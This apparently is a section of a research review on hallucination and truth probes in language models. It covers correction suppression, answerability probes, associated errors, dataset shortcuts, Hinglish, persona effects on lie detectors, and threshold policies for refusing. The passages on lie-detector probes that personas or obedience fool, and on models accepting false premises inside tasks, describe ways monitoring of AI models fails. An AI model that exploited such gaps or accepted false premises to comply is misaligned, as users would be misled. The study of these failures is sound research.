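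Steering also worked on Gemma 2 2B. Adding a vector slightly shorter than the hidden state turned 40% of confabulations into full refusals, compared with at most 20% for random directions. Llama 3.2 3B confabulated on only 12 of the questions about later events, too few for a clear result.

Kazei suggests that Qwen3-1.7B answers by default and refuses only when something in the question, usually a recent date, triggers a refusal. Claude 3.5 Haiku does the reverse, refusing by default. A search of more than 32,000 autoencoder features found several for refusals but none that marked confabulations in general. This fits Kazei's suggestion, although the autoencoder captured only about half the variation in Qwen's hidden states.

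Kazei groups Llama 3.2 3B with Haiku because Llama refused 97.5% of the later-event questions it didn't answer correctly. But a high refusal rate doesn't establish that a model refuses by default, because a model that normally answers but reliably detects missing knowledge would also refuse most of these questions.

### Corrections that disappear inside a task

A model may also correct a false claim in one prompt and accept it in another. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, tested eight models on 300 requests with false premises. One request was for a summary of Einstein's acceptance speech for winning the Nobel Prize for relativity, though he won it for explaining the photoelectric effect. The study presented each request both alone and inside a routine task that stated the user's purpose and the required format and included an instruction discouraging unsolicited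 comments. The table gives the percentage of false premises that each model corrected.

| Model | Alone | Inside a task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7 | 15.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0 | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.3 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0 | 52.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7 | 79.7 |

Missing knowledge can't explain these drops, because the models corrected most of the same claims when the claims appeared alone. Chen and colleagues call this effect correction suppression. It affected between 19% and 90% of the claims that each model corrected when they appeared alone.

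The rates probably overstate how often a typical task request suppresses a correction. The researchers tried up to ten versions of the task for each premise, and report a median of between one and four tries before a model complied. A premise therefore seems to count as suppressed if any version got the model to comply. Part of the effect is also obedience to the instruction against unsolicited comments, which gives the model a reason not to correct the user.

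To look for a mechanism, Chen and colleagues took 134 premises that Qwen3.5-9B corrected when they appeared alone but accepted inside a task, and compared the model's internal states in the two conditions.

Chen and colleagues first checked whether the model processed the false claim differently between conditions. At the claim's own tokens, the hidden states had a cosine similarity above 0.99 at every layer. The tokens' surprisal, which measures how improbable they were under the model, was also closely correlated (r = 0.96). Chen and colleagues conclude that the model still registers the error inside the task.

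This evidence is weaker than it looks because hidden states often share large components unrelated to the property under study, so two states can have a high cosine similarity despite a small but important difference. Improbable text also isn't necessarily false, and a correlation can stay high even if surprise falls for every claim. Comparing the claims with true versions of them would show whether these measures detect falsehood at all.

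At the last token of the prompt, hidden states in the two conditions were similar in layers 3 to 7 and differed most in layers 11 to 23. Chen and colleagues interpret this as the point that determines whether the model corrects or complies. But the prompts also differ in wording, and hidden states at the last token would reflect that difference however the model went on to respond. Comparing task prompts that led to corrections with task prompts that didn't would separate the two explanations.

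In layers 3 to 11, the false claim received about 0.6 times as much attention inside a task as it did alone. In layers 19 to 27, it received 2 to 2.3 times as much. A longer prompt leaves less attention for each part, which could explain the early drop but not the later rise. Chen and colleagues suggest that attention returns to the claim only after the model has settled on its response. The pattern fits this explanation, but they didn't test it by changing the attention directly.

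Their main fix is to steer the model towards its behaviour on the plain request. They compute

direction = average of (hidden state for the request alone − hidden state for the request inside a task)

and add it at layer 11 for every token the model generates. On the 134 suppressed premises, this raised Qwen3.5-9B's correction rate from 0 to 58.2%. Simply instructing the model to check facts raised it to 20.5%. In a separate comparison, a random direction reached 10% and the learned direction 50%, so the direction does influence corrections.

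The steering lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, from 77.6% to 61.0%. A second method, which uses no fixed direction, finds the tokens whose share of attention rises most between early and late layers, averages their hidden states, and adds the result back at the final layer. With this method, the model corrected 32.8% of the premises and its MMLU-Pro score did not fall. Llama 3.1 8B already corrected 39.6% of these premises inside a task. Steering raised that to 53.7%, and the second method raised it to 50.0%.

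None of the reported measures covers how often the steered models object to true claims, so it's hard to tell whether the methods restore the correction of false claims specifically or make the models more likely to object to claims in general.

### Answerability and abstention in Llama 3.1 8B

A probe can decode information that a model's behaviour hardly reflects, as in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On SelfAware, a linear probe on the last prompt token separated answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% balanced accuracy by about layer 15 of 32, but the model abstained on only 252 of the 1,032 unanswerable questions (24.4%).

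It also abstained on 641 of the 2,337 answerable questions, or 27.4%. Whether it abstained therefore had almost no relation to whether the question had an answer. Abstention may have depended more on whether the model could recall the fact, because Llama 3's refusal training would encourage it to refuse obscure trivia but not philosophical questions.

A stronger internal signal didn't make abstention more likely either. Along the difference-of-means direction, the unanswerable questions that the model answered were slightly further from the answerable questions than the unanswerable ones it declined. The gap was about a third of the spread within each group. If the signal triggered refusals, you would expect the declined questions to be further away.

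The two headline figures overstate how often the model answered despite an internal signal that should have led it to abstain. The probe's 97.4% partly reflects the wording of SelfAware's questions. The 24.4% depends on a 3-billion-parameter judge model that sorted replies into answers and abstentions, and a person checked only 15 of its labels. If someone asks about the meaning of life, a reply that sets out several views may be better than a refusal, but this scheme could count it as an answer.

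The test also did not change the hidden states. Even if answerability is only weakly related to abstention, information about it could still affect the wording or content of an answer. Slobodkin and colleagues' erasure experiment suggests that Flan-UL2, at least, does use such information.

### Missing knowledge, a blocked signal or training

There are three main explanations for why a model confabulates instead of refusing or correcting a question. They imply different probe results and different fixes.

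| Explanation | Can a probe find a warning signal? | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the knowledge | No, beyond clues in the wording | Supplying the missing information |
| The signal doesn't reach the output | Yes | Connecting the signal to the reply |
| Training rewards answering | Yes | Different training or instructions |

Missing knowledge best explains why a model can't name the director of a film released after its training cutoff. It doesn't explain why the model guesses, because a model can lack a fact and still have an internal signal that it lacks it. It also doesn't explain failures where the model demonstrably has the relevant fact, as with the premises in Chen and colleagues' experiment, or the party positions that GPT-4o gave correctly when asked directly but failed to use to correct a false presupposition.

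Ruscio and Thompson (2026) argue in *The Phenomenology of Hallucinations* that an internal signal can fail to reach the output. In Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B, small changes along a direction that separates factual questions from impossible ones affected the next token no more than changes along a random direction. They then connected a probe directly to the output, so that higher predicted uncertainty raised the score of a word such as "unsure". The refusal rate on questions that the models often get wrong rose from 0% to at least 99.75% in both models.

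This shows that a probe can trigger a refusal, but it doesn't show that a blocked connection caused the original errors, because raising a word's score enough will make the model produce it no matter why it didn't before. The models normally got 20% to 30% of these questions right, so refusing all of them also lost the correct answers. These were also base models, without the instruction tuning that might have taught them to refuse.

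Ruscio and Thompson trace the problem to the way models learn to predict text. For each token, training adjusts the scores in proportion to

p − y

where p is the model's probability for each possible token and y is 1 for the token that actually follows and 0 for the others. For a single text, this adjustment disappears only when the model gives the actual next token a probability of 1. They conclude that training constantly pushes models towards confidence.

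Training on text can teach a model to be uncertain, because the model learns from many texts. If half of the texts with the same beginning continue with "yes" and half with "no", the training adjustments cancel out when the model gives each word a probability of 0.5. But the model will learn to write "I don't know" only where people tend to write it, and people who don't know an answer often write nothing.

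Training that favours answering explains more of the evidence. Without the chat format, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about Michael Batkin's sport with "pickleball", but in the chat format it responded that it couldn't find a record of him. Slobodkin and colleagues' results also support this explanation. A hint in the prompt helped their models recognise unanswerable questions, and a few extra words could hardly have done that if the signal had no route to the output.

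Training could still favour answers by weakening the signal's effect on the reply, in which case the last two explanations would both be right. Che and Li's swaps could help test this. Researchers could train two versions of a model, one with examples of refusals and one without, then copy the familiarity signal between matched questions in each. If refusal training strengthens the signal's effect, the copied signal should change the reply more often in the version trained on refusals, even if probes score equally well on both.

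## Where hallucination probes fail

A probe with a high test score can still miss many errors in practice. This is partly due to flawed tests, such as benchmarks whose prompts contain the answer. But probes also fail on fair tests, because some errors arise in much the same way as correct answers, and because a probe can learn features of its training data that change with the dataset, the language or the role that a prompt gives the model.

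### Errors that resemble recall

A model can get a fact wrong because it has learned almost nothing about the subject, or because it has learned a strong association that leads to the wrong answer. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls the first kind of error an unassociated hallucination and the second an associated hallucination. In the paper's examples, a model that has learned almost nothing about Brenda Johnston may guess that she was born in Portland, while a model may answer that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because his name and the city often appear together in its training text. The paper also wrongly gives Obama having studied in Chicago as an example of a correct answer. He taught there, but studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

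To sort real errors this way, Cheang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 prompts about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. They blocked the attention that carries information from the person's name to the end of the prompt, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They counted an error as associated if this change was larger than the average for correct answers. On Llama, 1,406 of the 8,787 errors (16%) were associated.

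The table shows each probe's AUROC on Llama 3 8B for distinguishing one kind of error from correct answers. Each probe was trained on 1,000 errors of that kind and 1,000 correct answers.

| Detector | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the hidden states at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on the attention paid to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
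| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Monthly Wikipedia views of the person's page | 0.48 | 0.87 |

On Mistral 7B, the last-token probe scored 0.63 on associated errors and 0.92 on unassociated ones. On Llama, sampling the answer five times and checking for agreement had the same weakness, scoring 0.62 and 0.84 respectively. A model that associates Obama with Chicago will tend to repeat that answer across samples.

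Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. On this view, a probe that flags the Portland guess has detected an unfamiliar name. The Wikipedia figures support this conclusion. Page views don't depend on the model, yet they separate unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.87, and the best probe's AUROC is only 0.06 higher.

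On associated errors, however, the best probe beats page views by 0.21 AUROC, so the hidden states contain some information about correctness beyond fame. The sorting method also makes associated errors hard to detect by design, because it counts an error as associated only if the error depended on the name more than the average correct answer did. Cheang and colleagues also corrupted the hidden states at the name, which affected associated errors and correct answers similarly. The overlap between the two therefore seems real, but the exact AUROC depends on the cutoff they chose for sorting errors.

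In use, this failure would show up as confident, unflagged mistakes about well-known people. In the most popular of three groups, Llama answered 52% of prompts correctly, made associated errors on 14% and unassociated errors on 34%. With a threshold of 0.5, the last-token probe caught 60% of associated errors and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers. For every 100 prompts about this group, the probe would catch about 8 of the 14 associated errors and flag about 17 of the 52 correct answers.

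The same overlap limits refusal training. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to refuse 1,000 prompts that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 that it had answered correctly. On new prompts, the fine-tuned model refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. It refused about as many, 29.5%, of the prompts it had previously answered correctly. When trained on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new prompts that had led to such errors.

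Some confident errors occur even when the model knows the right answer. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) checked that Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B consistently answered a question correctly, then looked for equivalent prompts that made them get it wrong. They report that in 9% to 43% of cases, the model gave a wrong answer with high certainty despite knowing the right one. A probe trained on such cases did better than general-purpose methods for reducing hallucinations, but only by 1% to 5%.

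### Shortcuts that disappear on new data

A probe may also do well on its own dataset by learning something unrelated to errors. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found a clear case in RAGTruth, the collection of question answers, summaries and descriptions of structured data based on supplied documents. In the test set for Llama 2 7B, about 82% of the data descriptions contained hallucinations, compared with about 35% of the answers and 34% of the summaries.

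A rule that flags every data description and nothing else therefore looks like a decent detector. Data descriptions make up 54% of the hallucinated responses and 12% of the sound ones, which gives

AUROC = 0.5 + (0.54 − 0.12)/2 = 0.71

The rule doesn't use the response. The next table compares it with a logistic probe and two published detectors, all on Llama 2 7B. SAPLMA is the small network described earlier that takes one hidden state as input. ReDeEP compares how much the model attends to the supplied document with how much its feed-forward steps change the output, on the theory that hallucinations occur when the model's own knowledge overrides the document. The last column gives the AUROC on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, for detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth.

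| Detector | RAGTruth, all tasks | Questions | Data descriptions | Summaries | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is it a data description?" | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Logistic probe | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

Every detector scores higher on the combined data than on any single task, which suggests that much of the combined score comes from recognising the task. The task is easy to recognise from hidden states. A probe on the last layer identified the data descriptions, which start from JSON text, with an AUROC of 1.0. None of the detectors did much better than guessing on SQuAD. With Llama 3 8B, ReDeEP's score on Dolly fell from 0.62 to 0.50 when its settings came from RAGTruth instead of Dolly, even though it has only a few settings to tune.

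The results are strong evidence against relying on these detectors, but weaker evidence against hidden-state detectors in general. The probes were poor to begin with. In a separate test of transfer between RAGTruth's tasks, the logistic probe scored only 0.56 to 0.60 on the task it was trained on, which left little room for its score to fall on other tasks. Rathmayr and colleagues' probes, with better regularisation and observer models, did much better on RAGTruth's questions. Dubanowska and colleagues also chose the layers that worked best on the combined data, which may have favoured layers that are good at recognising the task.

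Other tests suggest that the problem isn't limited to RAGTruth. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier studies relied too much on artificial sentences. The team built more plausible true and false statements, some from tables of facts and others from each model's own answers to questions. On two open models, they only partly confirmed the earlier findings, and detection remained difficult on the model-generated statements. Kazei's correctness probes for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B also lost most or all of their advantage on new question sets, and Wagner's answerability probes did much worse on CREPE than on SelfAware.

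A detector with this flaw would pass its validation test but flag the wrong replies in use. For example, a detector trained on all of RAGTruth might flag nearly every reply based on JSON, including the correct ones, and give almost arbitrary scores to everything else. Checking the AUROC separately for each kind of task would reveal the problem before deployment.

### Shifts that normalisation can remove

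Sometimes a probe still ranks errors correctly on a new kind of text, but all its scores shift. For example, the hidden states for medical questions may differ from those for legal questions by a vector c because of vocabulary and format. A linear probe with weights w then adds w·c to the score of every medical question, whether or not the answer is right.

Suppose that a probe gives correct answers to legal questions an average score of 0 and wrong ones an average of 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is 0.92, and a threshold of 1 catches 84% of the errors while flagging 16% of the correct answers. If answers to medical questions all score 4 higher, the AUROC on those questions alone is still 0.92, because the shift doesn't change how the answers rank against each other. But the threshold of 1 now flags almost every medical answer. If a test combines equal numbers of legal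 and medical questions, the AUROC drops to 0.73, because correct medical answers usually score higher than wrong legal ones.

Domain normalisation removes this shift by subtracting each domain's average hidden state, computed over a batch of examples, from every state in that domain. It needs no labels for right and wrong answers. In the example, it restores the combined AUROC to 0.92 and makes one threshold work for both subjects. With many domains and large shifts, the combined AUROC would start near 0.5, so normalisation could raise it by about 0.4.

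A large gain of this kind doesn't mean the probe finds errors better within any one domain. Subtracting the same vector from every state can't change how a fixed linear probe ranks them. Dividing each number in the hidden state by its standard deviation in that domain can change the ranking, as can retraining the probe on the normalised states, but neither necessarily improves it.

Normalisation can also remove useful information. If wrong answers score 2 points higher than correct ones, a domain where 82% of answers are wrong will average about 1 point higher than a domain where 34% are wrong, even with no shift in vocabulary or format. Subtracting each domain's average removes this difference, so errors in the less reliable domain get lower scores than equally clear errors in the other. This would make a test on RAGTruth fairer by removing the shortcut, but a working system would lose the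 information that one task goes wrong much more often.

### Mixed Hindi and English

Most work on probes uses one language at a time, but hundreds of millions of people mix Hindi and English when they type, often within one sentence. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) tested whether probes trained on clean Hindi or English still work on this mixture, known as Hinglish. The models answered questions from a supplied passage. Singh made the Hinglish version by replacing up to about 40% of the nouns, verbs and other content words in 2,242 Hindi items with English ones.

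The table shows the AUROC at the best layer for each training language. An arrow separates the training language from the test language.

| Model | Token | English → English | English → Hinglish | Hindi → Hinglish | Hinglish → Hinglish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Last of prompt | 0.769 | 0.898 | 0.953 | 0.932 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Last of answer | 0.811 | 0.924 | 0.963 | 0.949 |
| Mistral-7B | Last of prompt | 0.755 | 0.917 | 0.939 | 0.893 |
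| Mistral-7B | Last of answer | 0.894 | 0.939 | 0.991 | 0.977 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Last of prompt | 0.771 | 0.876 | 0.943 | 0.962 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Last of answer | 0.837 | 0.934 | 0.964 | 0.981 |

The probes scored between 0.876 and 0.991 on Hinglish without any Hinglish training, so language mixing doesn't appear to make them fail. Probes on the last answer token did better than probes on the last prompt token in every case, and probes trained on Hindi did better than probes trained on English.

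But the Hinglish scores look too good. All six English probes did better on Hinglish than on English, and you'd expect the reverse if the new language made detection harder. The labels may explain this. Singh counted an answer as a hallucination if it shared too few words with the reference answer. By this measure, Llama was right 86% of the time in English and 24% in Hinglish, while Mistral went from 61% to under 1%. The Hinglish rates are very low for questions whose answers are in the passage. A correct answer in English would share no words with a Hindi reference and would count as a hallucination, so the probes may partly be predicting which language or format the model will use.

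The Hindi-trained probes had a further advantage because each Hinglish test question is an edited copy of a Hindi question in their training data, with much of the wording intact. Singh attributes their success to the shared script and grammar, but this overlap may also have helped. It would explain why they sometimes beat probes trained on Hinglish itself, which Singh tested only on questions left out of their training data.

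The Llama results deserve the most weight because the Hindi data for Mistral included only 17 answers counted as correct. Natural Hinglish may be harder than Singh's version, since people often write Hindi in Latin letters and spell it inconsistently.

A probe that ranks Hinglish answers well may still miss most errors if its threshold was set for English. Suppose a company sets its detector to flag the riskiest 14% of answers because that is Llama's error rate in English. If the error rate in Hinglish is 76%, flagging 14% of Hinglish answers would miss at least four in five errors. Users who write in Hinglish would then get far more wrong answers without a warning, despite the probe's high AUROC.

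### Instructions and personas

Changing the prompt can change a probe's readings even when the statement stays the same. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compared truth probes, which separate true statements from false ones, trained on prompts with and without an instruction to judge whether the statement was correct. For factual statements, the two sets of probes learned directions nearly at right angles to each other, and probes trained without the instruction didn't transfer reliably to prompts that included it. Arithmetic was less affected. Different wordings of the instruction produced similar directions, so the main change came from having an instruction at all.

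Role-play is a harder case because a role can call for a false answer. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes from earlier studies would still flag such answers. It used 8,916 answers from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Half were correct answers given in the models' usual assistant role, and half were false answers given in 15 roles, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of the state in Orwell's *1984*.

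Most of the probes succeeded at first, but each model had given its true answers under the assistant prompt and its false ones under a persona prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same persona prompt. They also tested whether probes confuse true answers with answers that follow instructions. For example, a prompt might ask for 7 + 6 in square brackets and offer "(13)", which is right but in the wrong format, and "[11]", which is wrong but in the right format. The table gives the AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for four of the eight earlier probes and for a new one.

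| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Statements after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

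A score of 0.03 is much worse than guessing, because the probe nearly always rates the obedient wrong answer as more truthful than the disobedient right one. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that confusing truthfulness with obedience helps explain why probes fail under a persona. It can't be the whole explanation, since the first two probes in the table fail the obedience test badly, yet their scores barely drop when both answers follow the same persona prompt. The probes differ more clearly in their training data, since only the two that failed under a persona had learned from examples in which the instructions revealed whether the answer was honest.

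*Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, November 2026) reports preliminary results on whether truth directions affect what a model writes when it plays a role. Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models took on the persona of a European scholar living in 1500. The share of that period's falsehoods that they called true rose from 3–6% to 41–89%, and the readings of truth probes moved the same way. Yet removing the truth directions from the hidden states reduced the persona's effect by only 0–13%. If a persona raised the rate from 5% to 60%, removing the directions would lower it to 53% at best.

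Even a probe at the position of the generated answer accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect, though its readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94. Ghosh is fairly confident that the effect occurs across the four model families, but less sure of the mechanism. Ghosh tested only linear probes, and other directions or layers could hold copies of the same information, as in Che and Li's swaps on Llama.

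A persona prompt might also make a probe rate every statement as more true. *When Role Playing Do Models Believe What They Say* controls for this by comparing two kinds of statement on the same topic. Both are false today, but people in the persona's time believed only one. If the probe's reading rises only for the statement the persona would accept, a general shift can't explain the rise.

Even ordinary personas can shift a probe's readings. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) compared readings under liberal and conservative personas in eight models. Every statistically significant difference in its truth and morality probes was in the direction you'd expect from the persona's politics, except for one in Gemma 3 4B.

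A probe that follows the persona would give no warning when one matters most. A chatbot playing an astrologer could tell a user that the planets cause illness, and the probe might score the claim as true because it fits the role. Steering the model along the probe's direction might not correct the claim either. None of these persona experiments used questions with false presuppositions, so it isn't known whether a user's mistaken assumption can shift a probe in the same way.

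### What better data, layers and normalisation can fix

Many of these failures may come from poor probe training, and the persona results support this explanation. The new probe by von Klinski and colleagues is an ordinary logistic classifier trained on simple facts. The main addition to its training data is a set of questions where the prompt orders the model to give the wrong answer, so that truth and obedience conflict. The probe scored perfectly on the obedience test, but it had trained on similar conflicts. Its score of 0.98 under a shared persona prompt is better evidence, because its training data did not include those personas.

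This approach removes only the confusions that researchers have thought of. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two related tests, but only 0.17 when both answers followed the same persona prompt, so some other feature must have distorted its score there.

Training on broader data can also make shortcuts worse. A probe trained on ten datasets with different error rates can learn to recognise the dataset instead of the errors, as it can with RAGTruth's three tasks. Each source should therefore have roughly the same share of errors in training, and the final test should use a source that was not in the training data.

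More training examples are less likely to fix associated errors, because Cheang and colleagues trained their probes on exactly those errors and still reached only 0.69. That probe used only the final layer, and they didn't report a search over all the layers. Other studies usually get their best results nearer the middle, so a different layer might improve the score.

Choosing a layer requires suitable test data, however. The usual method is to pick the layer with the best validation score. For two of the older lie detectors, this selected layers 4 and 5 of Llama 3.3 70B, and von Klinski and colleagues had to use a separate role-play dataset to find better layers. Changing the layer also can't fix misleading training labels, and a probe may easily detect a shortcut, such as the presence of JSON, at many layers.

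Normalisation works best when a new subject, language or prompt shifts all the scores by about the same amount. It could correct for a persona that makes every statement look more true, but not for one that raises the scores of only the falsehoods the persona believes, because subtracting an average doesn't change the gap between those scores and the rest. It also can't separate associated errors from correct answers, because the two overlap within the same set of prompts. For those errors, Cheang and colleagues recommend checking answers against an outside source, which could show that Obama was born in Honolulu, even if the model strongly associates him with Chicago.

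## Using a probe to decide when to answer, correct or refuse

A probe outputs a score, which the system's operator has to turn into an action, such as answering as usual, searching for information, disputing the question's premise or declining to answer. The right threshold depends on how common bad questions are and how much harm each kind of mistake does, neither of which AUROC reflects.

### Thresholds and base rates

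Suppose an app receives 1,000 questions, and a quarter of them rest on a false presupposition. A threshold catches 70% of these but also flags 35% of the sound questions. It therefore flags 175 questions correctly and about 263 by mistake, so only 40% of the flags are right. In general,

share of flags that are right = cb / (cb + f(1 − b))

where b is the share of questions with a false presupposition (the base rate), c is the share of those that the threshold catches, and f is the share of sound questions it flags. The table keeps c at 70% and f at 35% and changes only the base rate.

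| Base rate | Correct flags per 1,000 questions | False alarms per 1,000 questions | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 350 | 175 | 67% |
| 25% | 175 | 263 | 40% |
| 10% | 70 | 315 | 18% |
| 5% | 35 | 333 | 10% |
| 2% | 14 | 343 | 4% |

The 70% and 35% rates are realistic. If the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, these rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.74, at the low end of what Wagner's best probes reached on CREPE, the set of Reddit questions. About 26% of CREPE's questions have false presuppositions, so the probe might be useful there. The share was under 5% in the filtered Google searches mentioned earlier, so at least nine in ten flags there would be false alarms.

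A flag from this probe doubles the odds that the question has a false presupposition, whatever the base rate, because 0.70/0.35 = 2. If false presuppositions are rare, most flags will still be wrong. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect made-up citations, gives a similar example. If 2% of citations were fabricated, only 4% of GPT-5.1's flags would be right.

A stricter threshold makes the probe's flags more reliable but misses more false presuppositions. With the same normal distributions, a threshold that flags only 10% of sound questions catches about 36% of those with false presuppositions. If 25% of all questions had false presuppositions, 54% of the flags would be right.

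Whether a probe is good enough depends on what the system does when the probe flags a question. If missing a false presupposition does k times as much harm as flagging a sound question, the system should flag any question whose probability of a false presupposition is above 1/(1 + k). An unnecessary quick search does little harm, so if a flag triggers a search, k might be 9 and the threshold 0.1. A needless refusal does more harm. If it does as much harm as a miss, k is 1 and the threshold is 0.5.

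The probability must also reflect how common unsound questions are. If a probe was trained on equal numbers of sound and unsound questions, as Wagner's was, an output of 0.67 means a two-in-three chance that a question is unsound only if half of all questions are unsound. If a quarter are, the same output means a probability of 0.40.

### Checking premises only on flagged questions

Wagner tested whether a probe could make a model's premise checking more selective, using 120 CREPE questions with false presuppositions and 120 without. All came from the half of the data not used to train the probe. Llama-3.1-8B responded to each question under two prompts. The standard prompt asked for an answer in a few words, and the challenge prompt told the model to point out any false assumption instead of answering.

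Under the standard prompt, the model never explicitly disputed a false presupposition, though a limit of 24 tokens gave it little room to do so. Under the challenge prompt, it disputed 74% of the false presuppositions but also 57% of the sound questions. The challenge prompt thus made the model object more often, but not much better at identifying which questions had false presuppositions. In one case, it wrongly objected that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, "is not an antibiotic".

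Wagner then used the challenge prompt only for the 35% of questions that the probe rated most likely to be unsound. For comparison, a random gate applied the prompt to the same number of randomly chosen questions. The table gives the percentage of questions whose premise each model disputed.

| When the challenge prompt applies | Llama-3.1-8B, false premise | Llama-3.1-8B, sound | Qwen2.5-7B, false premise | Qwen2.5-7B, sound |
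|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 74 | 57 | 76 | 78 |
| At random (35%) | 26 | 20 | 27 | 27 |
| When the probe flags the question (35%) | 42 | 14 | 41 | 16 |

The probe clearly beats the random gate on both models. Wagner reports that it roughly triples precision, the share of challenges that are justified, but the rates in the table imply a smaller gain. When half the questions are unsound, Llama's precision rises from 56% to 75%. When a quarter are unsound, as in real use on Reddit, it rises from 30% to 50%.

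On 1,000 such questions, always using the challenge prompt would produce 185 justified challenges and about 428 unjustified ones. The gate would produce 105 of each. That is 80 fewer justified challenges and more than 300 fewer unjustified ones, which is worthwhile if users find baseless corrections annoying or confusing.

A justified challenge can still contain a wrong correction. An automatic comparison with CREPE's reference corrections confirmed the correction in only 53% of Llama's explicit challenges to false premises. If the gated replies were equally accurate, about 56 of the 105 justified challenges would contain the right correction. The true number may be higher, because the comparison missed some correct paraphrases.

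Acting on a probe's flag can also damage a correct answer. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) planted errors in the context that five models were reasoning from. A probe detected the errors with an AUROC above 0.98 but didn't predict whether they would reach the final answer. One repair that the probe triggered made correct answers wrong nearly as often as it fixed wrong ones. A system that acts on a probe's flags therefore needs testing on its final answers as well as on the accuracy of the flags.

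### Two thresholds with separate limits

Disputing a premise doesn't help when the question is sound but the model doesn't know the answer. Wagner's two-threshold policy handles both false premises and missing knowledge by giving an answer only if the answerability score from a hidden-state probe and the model's confidence are both high enough. The confidence score comes from the token probabilities of a short draft answer. The system can reject a question with a low answerability score before drafting anything.

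Under Wagner's policy, the system declines to answer when either the answerability score or the confidence is low. A system could instead check the question's premise when the answerability score is low, and run a search when only the confidence is low.

The policy has to keep as many correct answers as possible within two limits:

- it may answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions;
- it may give at most 50% of the wrong answers that the model would otherwise give to answerable questions.

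Wagner used SelfAware, which mixes trivia with questions nobody can answer, and certified the policy in four steps:

1. Train the scores and choose both thresholds on one set of questions, then freeze them.
2. Run the policy on a separate certification set and count how many of its n unanswerable questions the policy answers. Call this number k.
3. Find the rate u at which k or fewer answers would occur only 5% of the time. This is the exact binomial upper bound.
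4. Do the same for wrong answers, and issue the certificate only if both bounds are within their limits.

The equation for step 3 is

Σ C(n, i) uⁱ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing over i from 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions from n. With Llama-3.1-8B, the policy answered none of the 41 unanswerable questions. The equation then reduces to (1 − u)⁴¹ = 0.05, so u is about 7%. The policy also gave 3 of 18 wrong answers. That is an observed rate of 17%, but the upper bound is 38% because the sample is so small. Each bound has at most a 5% chance of being too low, so both hold with at least 90% confidence.

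Strict limits need much more data. To certify that a system answers at most 1% of the questions it should decline, you would need 299 unanswerable questions in the certification set, and the system would have to decline every one.

The next table gives the share of correct answers each policy kept on a third set of questions. A tick means the policy met both limits on the certification set. A classifier computes the combined score from both signals.

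| Policy | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 0.12 ✓ | 0.38 | 0.27 ✓ | 0.31 ✓ | 0.41 |
| Answerability threshold | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.55 ✓ | 0.44 ✓ | 0.35 ✓ |
| Both thresholds | 0.62 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 ✓ | 0.47 ✓ |
| Combined score | 0.88 ✓ | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.81 ✓ | 0.47 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the two-threshold policy kept 75% of the correct answers, while a confidence threshold alone kept 31%. Confidence separates the groups poorly, so a threshold strict enough to meet the limits also rejects many correct answers.

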